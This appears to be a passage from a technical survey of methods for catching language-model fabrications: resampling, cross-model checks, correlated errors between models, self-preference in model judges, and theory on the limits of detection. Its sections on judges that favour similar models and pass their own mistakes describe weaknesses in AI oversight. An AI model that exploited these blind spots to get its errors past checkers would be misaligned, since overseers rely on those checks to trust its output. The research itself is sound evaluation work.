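One paper tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions, before and after post-training. An answer counted as confident if the geometric mean of its word probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061. The increase is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the paper gives two different counts for some models, such as 97 and 63 for the base version of Mistral-7B.

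Only 5% to 16% of each post-trained model's wrong answers were confident. But about a quarter of the confident answers from Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B were wrong, so high confidence was a poor reason to trust those models' answers.

Huang and colleagues resampled 1,000 confident errors from these two models ten times each. At a temperature of 0.7, 68% of the errors persisted in Mistral-7B and 72% in Qwen3-8B. At a temperature of 1, the figures fell to 44% and 50%, but mostly because the models gave different wrong answers. The correct answer appeared in only 12% and 11% of cases.

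In another test, agreement between ten samples was barely better than guessing at separating 500 confident errors from 500 confident correct answers. The AUROC was 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. Raising the temperature to 1 hardly helped, presumably because correct answers began to vary as well.

The selection explains part of this result. When a model gives an answer a very high probability, the samples will usually agree, whether the answer is right or wrong. Huang and colleagues kept only such answers, which left out the cases where resampling works best. The models' probabilities still gave some indication of which answers were wrong. A measure of how widely a model spread its probability over all possible next words reached 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B. Where a service reveals these probabilities, they may be a better guide to confident errors than repeated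 answers, and they take less computation to obtain.

Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 after post-training. The 0.51 probably describes only confident errors, because a score that low for all errors would be hard to reconcile with other results for post-trained models. Farquhar and colleagues found scores of 0.78 to 0.81, and *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) found 0.66 to 0.78 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

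Li and colleagues tried to make the errors easier to detect by changing the generator. They trained each model on several wordings of the same correct answer, or trained it to prefer varied sets of answers to repetitive ones. They wanted the model to be less fixed on a single wording, so that its wrong answers would differ from one another in meaning while its correct ones differed only in phrasing.

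Semantic entropy usually worked better after this training. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.84 with both kinds of training. Ordinary training on single answers alone raised it to 0.80, so variety accounts for only part of the gain. This approach also requires retraining the generator, which most users of commercial models can't do.

### How common repeated errors are

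Estimates of how often models repeat their mistakes depend heavily on what counts as a repeat. When Li and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B ten times on general-knowledge questions, about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten runs. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) drew three samples and counted an error as repeated if at least two of them matched. By that rule, 16% to 77% of errors were repeated, depending on the model and the questions.

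The two-out-of-three rule is much looser than Tan and colleagues' test. An answer that a model gives 60% of the time would pass the two-out-of-three rule about 65% of the time, but would almost never appear in all 15 of 15 samples. Darshan and colleagues' first method also matched answers by the words they shared. When the researchers instead required answers to entail each other, the range fell to 7–56%.

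Some of these repeated "errors" may not be fabrications. Darshan and colleagues counted a question as an error if none of the three samples contained the right answer. In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 was asked about the religion of St George's Cathedral and replied all three times that it couldn't determine which cathedral was meant. Such replies were rare in the two models for which they counted them, but they give no count for Llama.

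Researchers tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, mainly to find out how much harder errors are to detect when a model repeats them each time it is asked. Two of the models write from left to right, as most language models do. The other two are diffusion models, which start with masked text and fill it in over many steps. Disagreement between samples separated varying errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, compared with 0.34 to 0.55 for repeated errors.

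Darshan and colleagues warn that this comparison is circular. They sorted the errors by how much the samples agreed and then tested a detector that measures the same agreement, so a large gap was almost certain. They therefore scored the same two groups of errors with other measures, such as how much the full responses varied in wording or meaning. The gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29 but remained for every model and every set of questions.

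These other measures still used the same three samples that the researchers had used to sort the errors. For one of the diffusion models, LLaDA, they had 18 samples per question, so they could sort the errors with nine and score them with the other nine. The gap remained clear on two sets of questions but nearly disappeared on the third, which covers many obscure subjects. Each set had only 50 questions, so this is weak evidence either way, but it suggests that the size of the gap in the first comparison is misleading.

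Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. When asked to name Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream, the other diffusion model, gave three different wrong answers. There were 347 questions on which both models failed. LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's answers varied on 181 of these, and both models repeated an error on only 67. A user therefore can't assume that resampling will work as well on one generator as it did on another.

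### What resampling costs

Semantic entropy requires ten extra answers to every question and comparisons between them. The checker makes nine comparisons if all ten answers agree and 45 if they all differ, and it runs each comparison in both directions.

Longer texts require more model calls. Passages in the SelfCheckGPT test averaged eight sentences, so comparing each sentence with 20 samples took an LLM judge 160 calls per passage. Manakul and colleagues therefore suggest that the NLI variant, which scored almost as well, is more practical. In the biography test, each claim needed two requests for questions and 18 new answers, so checking a one-paragraph biography with about seven claims took roughly 140 calls, not counting the comparison of meanings.

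The University of Oxford quotes Yarin Gal, the senior researcher on the semantic entropy study, as calling the extra computation "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. That is easier to accept for one medical question than for every sentence a company publishes. It also depends on the generator, because a model that reasons at length before it answers has to do so again for each of ten more answers. For some questions, the same money would pay for a search, which can also catch an error that the generator repeats.

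Fewer calls may be enough if the checker combines several signals. In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 31 measurements from 28 to 30 calls to Mistral-7B, including how much the model's answers changed when they reworded the question. The classifier's AUROC was 0.81, and a version that used five calls reached 0.78. On the same questions, semantic entropy alone reached 0.60 and SelfCheckGPT-style checks reached 0.58.

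Two features of this test make the results doubtful. An answer counted as correct if its wording scored as similar enough to a reference answer, so an answer with a wrong but similar name or date can easily pass. The test also pooled seven sets of questions with error rates from 27% to 85%, so the classifier could raise its score by recognising the type of question. Within single sets, its AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.75.

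The lowest of these scores was for yes-or-no questions. With only two possible answers, a model that slightly favors the wrong one will often repeat it. The classifier also did poorly on questions that have no answer, because Mistral-7B consistently invented one instead of declining. Resampling works better for open questions, where guesses can vary more.

### Which generators the tests cover

Most of these findings come from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Those findings include all the detection scores for self-consistent errors, the post-training results and the detectability gap. Tan and colleagues counted errors in models with up to 72 billion parameters. The strongest generator in these studies is the 2023 version of GPT-4 that wrote Farquhar and colleagues' biographies, and that test had only 150 claims.

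The evidence on model size is mixed. Tan and colleagues' counts suggest that resampling will miss a growing share of errors as models improve. But Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked about equally well on models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Those models were older and made many mistakes, so even the largest may have made plenty of inconsistent errors that the method could detect.

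Published hallucination rates don't show whether resampling would catch a newer model's fabrications. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, often guessed in Artificial Analysis' test when it did not know the answer. Resampling should expose many of these guesses if they change from one run to the next, but it will miss them if post-training has made them stable. Rerunning the questions the model got wrong, ten times each, would show whether its guesses change.

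## Choosing a different model and the mistakes models share

Asking the generator again cannot expose a mistake that it makes every time. A different model may produce the right answer, even without a document or a search. This second model can judge the generator's answer, or a program can measure how likely the second model is to write the same answer. Neither method works when the second model makes the same mistake.

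### Measuring how unexpected an answer is

A language model can assign a probability to each token in a text that another model wrote. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use these probabilities to check answers. The checker processes the question and the generator's answer in a single pass and writes nothing. A program then computes the cross-model perplexity:

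- cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ₜ)

*T* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *p*ₜ is the checker's probability for token *t*, given the question and the tokens before it. The result is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. It is close to 1 if the checker would have expected the answer, and higher otherwise.

In Gorbett and Jana's example, Llama-3-8B wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Suppose the checker splits the year into two tokens and gives "19" a probability of 0.95 and "42" a probability of 0.02. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.138, so the perplexity is 7.3. If the checker instead gives each token of the correct year, 1941, a probability of 0.95, the perplexity is 1.05.

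The same pass yields a second score, cross-model entropy, which measures how widely the checker spreads its probability over all possible tokens at each position. It is high when the checker gives many tokens similar probabilities, regardless of which token the generator wrote there.

Neither score requires labelled examples, unlike the probes that Tan and colleagues trained on a second model's internal activity. Such probes also tend to work only for the model they were trained on. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple detector on one model's internal activity and applied it to another's. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52.

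Gorbett and Jana tested seven open models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters on questions from MMLU (multiple choice in 57 subjects), TriviaQA (trivia, with and without a passage to read) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own entropy, which measures its uncertainty as it writes. These averages cover 15 pairs of models in which the checker was more than five percentage points more accurate than the generator.

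| Method | MMLU | Trivia with a passage | Trivia without a passage | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's verdict on the answer | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Generator's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Checker answers too, and a program compares | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

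When checkers were asked whether an answer was correct, with no chance to reason first, the probability they gave to "Yes" was barely better than guessing, except on arithmetic. Larger models that reason before they judge may do much better. For small checkers, the probability they gave to the answer itself was a better guide.

The best method in three of the four columns was to have the checker answer the question and see whether the two answers matched. On MMLU this was hardly better than perplexity, because each answer is a single letter. Its perplexity is 1 divided by the checker's probability for that letter, which gives nearly the same information as comparing answers. On arithmetic the difference was large, but the checker had to write out its own solution to each problem. The main advantage of cross-model perplexity is that it takes little compute, so it is suitable for choosing which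 answers to check with a more compute-intensive method.

A correct answer in unusual words can also get a high perplexity because the checker would have phrased it differently. Comparing answers by meaning would avoid this problem. Gorbett and Jana found cross-model entropy less sensitive to unusual wording.

On MMLU, a pair's score showed no clear relation to how much more accurate the checker was than the generator (correlation 0.12, *p* = 0.71), though with so few pairs, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The best pair, Qwen-7B checking OLMo-7B, scored 0.90 with models of about the same size. On trivia with a passage, pairs with a more accurate checker tended to score higher (correlation 0.63), presumably because the checker needed knowledge that the generator lacked.

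Perplexity worked when the checker did not share the generator's error. When Llama-3-8B checked OLMo-7B on MMLU, average perplexity was about nine times as high on questions that only OLMo got wrong as on all the others, including those both models got wrong. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on trivia questions with a passage, where the two were almost equally accurate, perplexity's AUROC fell to 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85.

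### How often two wrong models agree

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used models' published answers from two leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. The leaderboard from the company Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

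When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance. Nearly every pair agreed more often than by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

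The chance level of 33% assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. Suppose models that miss a question choose one wrong option 70% of the time, another 20% and the third 10%. Two unrelated models that both miss the question would then agree 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Much of the agreement could therefore come from the questions rather than from similarities in how companies build their models. This makes little difference to a user, because the checker misses the error either way.

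Errors in the answer key could also raise the figure. If the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer appear to make the same mistake. This would affect accurate models most, because they make fewer real errors.

More accurate models agreed more on errors. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to the pairs on HELM. It predicts 60% agreement on errors for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Sharing a company adds 2 percentage points. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises 13.5 points, to about 74%. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a company added 7 points and sharing a basic architecture added 8, while the accuracy effect was smaller, at 5 points.

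Shared errors distort the scores one model gives another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from a company as a judge, grading other models against its answers instead of the answer key. Such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Shared errors can raise a generator's measured accuracy. In an example with 100 questions, a judge answers 80 correctly and a weaker generator answers 60 correctly, including 56 that the judge also gets right. On the generator's 40 errors, the judge is right 24 times, gives the same wrong answer 10 times and gives a different wrong answer 6 times. If the judge marks an answer correct whenever it matches its own, the generator's measured accuracy is 66% (56 + 10 matches out of 100) instead of 60%. The generator gains 10 points from shared errors and loses 4 on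 questions where it was right and the judge was wrong.

### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore devised a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, called CAPA:

- CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

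Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also captures how sure the models are.

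Goel and colleagues computed CAPA for 130 models on two difficult sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the increase. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

They also tested how similarity affects verdicts. Nine judges graded answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, this time without options or an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After a correction for the graded models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

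One of the judges, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. The judge therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order and probably marked many wrong answers from both as correct.

Similar knowledge is a likelier explanation for most of the effect than a familiar writing style, because CAPA measures similarity in the options the models chose, not in their prose. Style may still explain part of it. Goel and colleagues point out that their results are correlations. Showing that similarity causes the leniency would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

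### Shared errors in newer tests

Most of the models in these two studies are from 2024 or earlier, but later tests show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, however, at least one of the fifteen models gave the right answer.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested fifteen leading models and found that every model failed the same 16 of 480 questions (3.3%). A statistical model based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted far fewer shared failures. The gap remained with only one model from each company. However, 16 questions is a small sample, and the answer key may be wrong on some of them.

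Different models share some of their confident errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a small exploratory comparison of GPT and Claude models, paired at three sizes, the two smaller pairs chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

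Evidence from tasks other than multiple choice is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But forecasting errors can coincide without any model making a mistake. If three models all reasonably give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, all three have the same large error.

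### Agreement about things that don't exist

*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models agree even on questions that have no true answer. Thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families wrote 8,840 four-option questions about invented concepts in 17 college subjects, marking one option in each as "correct". The researchers then shuffled the options and gave the questions to all thirteen models in new conversations.

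The models chose the "correct" option in 54% of the questions they answered, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They did best on questions written by models from their own family. When the model writing the question first wrote a textbook paragraph about the invented concept, the figure rose to 86%, even though the answering models never saw the paragraph.

Some answers could be guessed from their length, because the "correct" option was often the longest in questions based on a paragraph. But length was not enough to explain the scores. Neither was picking the option whose words a model rated most probable, which gave about a third of the expected answers on questions written without a paragraph. Zhou and colleagues tried 340 questions themselves and did worse than all the models. Models from before ChatGPT could not pick out the expected answers either, not even one with 20 billion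 parameters.

The 54% shows that models make similar judgments about which invented detail is plausible. It does not measure how often two models would invent the same fact, since the question writer supplied all four options. Similar judgments are a problem for a checker with no evidence, because it may have little besides plausibility to go on and may accept a detail that another model made up.

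The models could often identify a concept as fictional when the researchers asked directly, but many of them still answered the multiple-choice questions. A checker might therefore do better if it were first asked whether the person, case or concept exists. All thirteen models are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test with newer ones.

### Leniency towards a model's own errors

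If different models share mistakes, two copies of the same model should share even more. Using one model as both generator and checker is convenient because a company has to pay for and maintain only one. But the experiments on this arrangement measure several things that are easy to confuse.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether a model corrects an error less often when the error appears in its own answer. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, then let the model continue. The "blind spot" is the fraction of corrections lost when the error is in the reply. If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 21% when it is in the model's reply, the blind spot is 1 − 21/60, or 65%.

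The blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models. These models had the knowledge to correct the errors, because they corrected them when the user made them. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show an assistant correcting itself.

A separate checker largely avoids this problem because it receives the answer as something to examine, not as the start of its own reply. But Tsui inserted these errors himself. When he took errors the models had really made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A new conversation therefore does little to help a model catch its real errors, which often reflect something it doesn't know or has learned wrongly.

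To test whether models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors, researchers have to vary both the generator and the checker. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage* with six open models that can process images. The models answered questions about medical images from five collections, then each model judged every wrong answer, including its own, without being told which model had written it. This gave 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers.

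Some checkers pass almost anything, and some generators make errors that are easy to believe, so Jin and colleagues corrected for both. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At these ratios, a checker that passes half of other models' errors would pass 70% to 90% of its own.

This could still be a checker's general tendency to accept its own answers, right or wrong. Jin and colleagues therefore ran another test with 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The table shows, in percentage points and after corrections, how much higher each checker's acceptance rate was for its own answers than for other models'.

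| Checker | Own wrong answers | Own correct answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 36.0 | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| Lingshu | 18.7 | 4.8 | 13.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 18.1 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.0 | 13.1 | 0.8 |
| MedGemma | 13.0 | 14.0 | −1.0 |
| Phi-4 | 5.8 | 12.9 | −7.1 |
| **Average** | **17.6** | **10.5** | **7.1** |

On average, the models favoured their own answers whether they were correct or wrong, but more strongly when they were wrong. The average difference of 7.1 points is statistically significant, but it depends heavily on Gemma-4 and would be 3.3 points without that model. Well over half of the leniency towards wrong answers also appears with correct ones, so the evidence for leniency specific to errors is only modest.

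Even the preference for correct answers need not be about style. A model that works out the answer again will usually reach the same conclusion and approve it, whether it is right or wrong. In a further test, Jin and colleagues hid the original wrong answer and asked the model the question again. In 79% of cases, it made the same error or a compatible one. A rule against favouring a familiar style, or a program that rewrites every answer in neutral words before the check, would not help in those cases.

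These effects may be this large only for medical images, where the checker has to spot the same faint detail that the generator missed. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters and accepted an average of 71% of their own wrong answers. Jin and colleagues found much lower false-accept rates on a sample of questions about everyday images.

### Why some measures find so little overlap

The 60% agreement on HELM is much higher than the 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated in Tan and colleagues' study. Much of the gap comes from the studies' different denominators. Suppose a generator gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and a checker gets 150 wrong. Both are wrong on 100, and they give the same wrong answer on 60 of those.

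| Same wrong answer as a share of | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that both get wrong | 100 | 60% |
| The generator's errors | 200 | 30% |
| Questions that at least one gets wrong | 250 | 24% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 6% |

Kim and colleagues used the first denominator, while Tan and colleagues used a version of the second. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the third, with repeated answers to each question. All three are valid, but the second is the most useful for someone choosing a checker. If the checker flags every answer that differs from its own, its false-accept rate is the share of the generator's errors that it repeats, here 30%.

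The type of question also affects how often two models give the same wrong answer. HELM's questions offer only three wrong options, so two wrong models will often pick the same one. Tan and colleagues asked for free-form answers, and there are many ways to get a name or a date wrong. In Gorbett and Jana's tests, comparing two models' answers worked far better on arithmetic, where almost any number is possible, than on multiple choice. Some of that difference arose because their checkers were also more accurate on arithmetic.

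Tan and colleagues also counted only errors that Llama repeated consistently, and Llama, the larger model, probably answered many of the questions that Qwen missed correctly. If Llama got half of those questions right, gave the same wrong answer as Qwen on 40% of the rest, and repeated that answer consistently in half of those cases, the overlap would be 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the two findings are compatible.

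Most fabrications in ordinary text are free answers, so the 60% figure is probably too pessimistic for them. The 9.6% figure may not hold for other pairs of models. Users can measure the rate for their own pair by collecting some of the generator's known errors and counting how many the checker passes.

### What a different model or new evidence adds

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared checkers from the generator's own family with checkers from other families, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems, from logic puzzles to general knowledge. It measured how much accuracy rises when only the answers that the checker accepts are kept. For example, if a generator is right 60% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, 77% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points.

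Accuracy improved least when models checked their own answers, somewhat more when another model from the same family checked them, and most when a model from a different family did. A model that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, so this comparison may understate how well strong models check their own answers. The false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong answers a checker accepts, doesn't have this limit, and it also favoured checkers from a different family. As models became better at solving the problems, they accepted more of the wrong answers from their own family but slightly fewer from other families.

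The newer models also had less to gain because many already check their work as they write. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models did so in only 1% to 2%. A second review by the same model may repeat a check it already made.

Changing the company or the architecture helps, but it doesn't make the errors independent. On the Hugging Face questions, when two average models from different companies and with different architectures were both wrong, they still chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, three times the chance level. Early results from Goel and colleagues suggest that even a quite different architecture, such as Mamba, may not make a model's errors much different.

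A more accurate checker is wrong on fewer of the generator's errors, but when it is wrong, it is more likely to give the same wrong answer. For example, if a checker fails on 60% of the generator's errors and gives the same wrong answer in half of those cases, it repeats 30% of the errors. A stronger checker that fails on 35% and gives the same wrong answer in three-quarters of those cases repeats about 26%. The stronger checker still repeats slightly fewer errors and should raise fewer false alarms, but the improvement is smaller than its accuracy alone would suggest.

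New evidence can help even when the model stays the same, provided that it settles the question. Jin and colleagues asked five models to check statements about whether a marked area lay in the left or right, or upper or lower, half of a medical image. The models gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts with no extra information, and in 57% when the prompt included the coordinate that settled the question. When the prompt instead included an equally accurate coordinate for the other axis, they were correct in 44% of attempts.

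The same team built a check that makes a model look for such evidence itself. The model first answers the question without seeing the original answer, then writes a neutral question about the detail where the two answers differ. In a fresh conversation, it examines the image with only that question, then decides which answer the observation supports. This cut the average false-accept rate from over 70% to 40%. The share of correct answers that the models accepted also fell, from about 84% to 62%, which means much of the improvement came from rejecting more answers, both correct and incorrect.

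Reliable outside evidence can have a much larger effect, as it did in Hu, Tong and colleagues' test with pairs of similar scientists. Without the scientists' profiles, models from all four companies made mistakes, so a checker from another company might well have chosen the same wrong name. For such errors, money may be better spent on finding the right document than on a second model.

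## When the checker is weaker than the generator

Someone who uses the strongest model available has no stronger one to check it with. Others could use a stronger checker but don't want to pay for it on every answer. In both cases, a weaker checker is useful only if judging an answer takes less ability than producing it. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them.

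### Why checking can be easier

When the checker is given a document, it only has to compare the claim with the relevant passage, which is how MiniCheck could match GPT-4 despite its small size.

Solutions to mathematical problems can also be easier to check than to find, because finding one can require searching through many possibilities. Suppose the task is to choose numbers from a list of 40 that add up to 1,000. There are about a trillion possible selections, but anyone can check a proposed one by adding it up. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of puzzle to prove that a text can be quick to check but NP-hard to generate, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

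They also calculate how much work a checker can save. Suppose a generator writes strings of 20 digits, each a random 0 or 1, and only a string of 20 zeros is acceptable. If the checker sees only finished strings, the generator writes about 21 million digits on average before one string passes (20 × 2^20). If the checker can reject each digit as it appears, the generator writes only about 40 on average. The calculation assumes the checker never makes a mistake.

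A claim such as "The trial ended in May" has no reasoning steps for a checker to follow. Without evidence, the checker has to rely on what it learned in training. Its only possible advantage over the generator is that recognising a fact may be easier than recalling it, just as people can recognise a name they couldn't recall.

### Recognising facts and recalling them

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested whether language models have this advantage. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. Throughout training, they asked the models direct questions about the facts and had them judge whether statements were true or false.

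The models learned to judge the invented facts before they could state them. At some points in training, their accuracy at judging was well above chance although they could answer almost none of the direct questions. During further training on unrelated facts, their ability to state the invented facts collapsed, but their ability to judge them declined more slowly. Larger models kept more of their ability to judge.

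A checker may therefore recognise a fact that it can't state, as long as its training text mentioned the fact often enough. Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models, using S&P 500 closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could both state and judge the facts that people write about most. They could judge facts with less coverage but often couldn't state them, and they could do neither for facts with very little coverage. For lottery numbers, a gap between the two abilities remained in every year.

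For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score only half the time, but when checking scores it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If 500 of 10,000 such claims were false, it would flag 440 false claims and 1,900 true ones, so 19% of its flags would be right. The share of false claims among those it passed would fall from 5% to 0.8%. A model that can give only half the scores can therefore still be a useful checker, if someone can deal with all 2,340 flags.

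The researchers made these wrong scores by altering correct ones. A real generator's fabrications may be harder to reject, since models tend to find the same invented details plausible. The choice of wrong answer mattered in another of the study's tests, on the weekly Billboard song chart. The models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same chart position in a neighbouring week than if the researchers had picked it at random from the top ten.

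A checker working from memory may also pass an outdated claim, even when it can give the current fact. After the researchers retrained the open models to replace an old answer with a new one, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as correct. Nothing in the new training sentences indicated that the old answer was now wrong, and news reports often omit this too.

Small checkers have particular trouble rejecting false statements. Davidson and colleagues compared large models with smaller versions of them, which developers usually train on a larger model's output. The smaller versions lost more of the ability to reject false statements than of the ability to accept correct ones. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, declined most direct questions about poorly covered facts but still gave verdicts on statements about them. A user who saw only those verdicts could not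 tell that many were guesses.

### What the theory proves

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a link between generating false statements and failing to recognise them. They divide all plausible statements into a set of valid ones, *V*, and a set of errors, *E*. They then define a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked uniformly at random from *E*. The generator's own probabilities serve as the classifier: a statement counts as valid if the generator gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The result is:

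- generator's error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of training text that the classifier accepts and the share of the generator's output that it accepts. Ordinary training on a large body of text tends to make δ small.

Twice the misclassification rate is the share of training text that the classifier rejects plus the share of *E* that it accepts. The generator gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so accepted errors make up at least as large a share of its output as they do of *E*. The classifier's rejection rates for training text and for the generator's output differ by at most δ. The rejected output consists of errors and valid statements. Each of these valid statements has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the output. Adding these amounts gives the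 bound.

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier gets 20% of the test wrong and δ is 1%, the generator's error rate is at least 38% under a version of the bound for questions. Conversely, a generator that is wrong 10% of the time can misclassify at most about 6% of the test. In this sense, generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

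The classifier can still miss the generator's own mistakes. Its threshold for a birthday is 1/364, or about 0.3%, so it accepts any wrong date to which the generator assigns a 30% probability. It does well on the test by rejecting random dates that the generator would hardly ever produce. The theorem also covers only the generator's own probabilities, so it doesn't limit how badly a separate checker might do. It is most informative for base models, because post-training can make δ large.

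Kalai and colleagues also derive a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A checker trained on much the same text would probably lack many of the same birthdays, and better reasoning wouldn't supply them.

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a program can learn to tell if a generator makes things up. The program has a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements true in it, but doesn't know which world is real. It receives true statements about the real world one at a time and can check whether the generator would produce any given statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always judges correctly whether the generator ever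 produces a falsehood.

A program that sees only true statements can learn to detect fabrications only if it could also learn which of a collection of possible worlds is real, and most collections don't allow this. For example, an endless street might have a house at every number, or only up to some last number. If a generator says there is a house at every number, a program that sees only real addresses can't determine whether the generator is wrong. If number 501 hasn't come up yet, the house may not exist, or its address may come later.

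A single address labelled "false" would settle the matter. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for every collection of worlds if the program receives labelled false statements as well as true ones. The program only has to wait for a labelled falsehood that the generator would produce. This result fits the practice of training checkers on both supported and unsupported claims, as MiniCheck's developers did.

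But the proof sets no limit on how many examples the program needs or how much computing it takes. It also assumes that every label is correct and leaves out the questions that users ask. The program decides whether the generator ever errs, not whether a particular statement is false. The theoretical model gives the program no documents or registries to consult, so its negative result doesn't rule out grounded checks. Neither theory provides a way to calculate a particular checker's false-accept rate.

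### Better generators make more convincing mistakes

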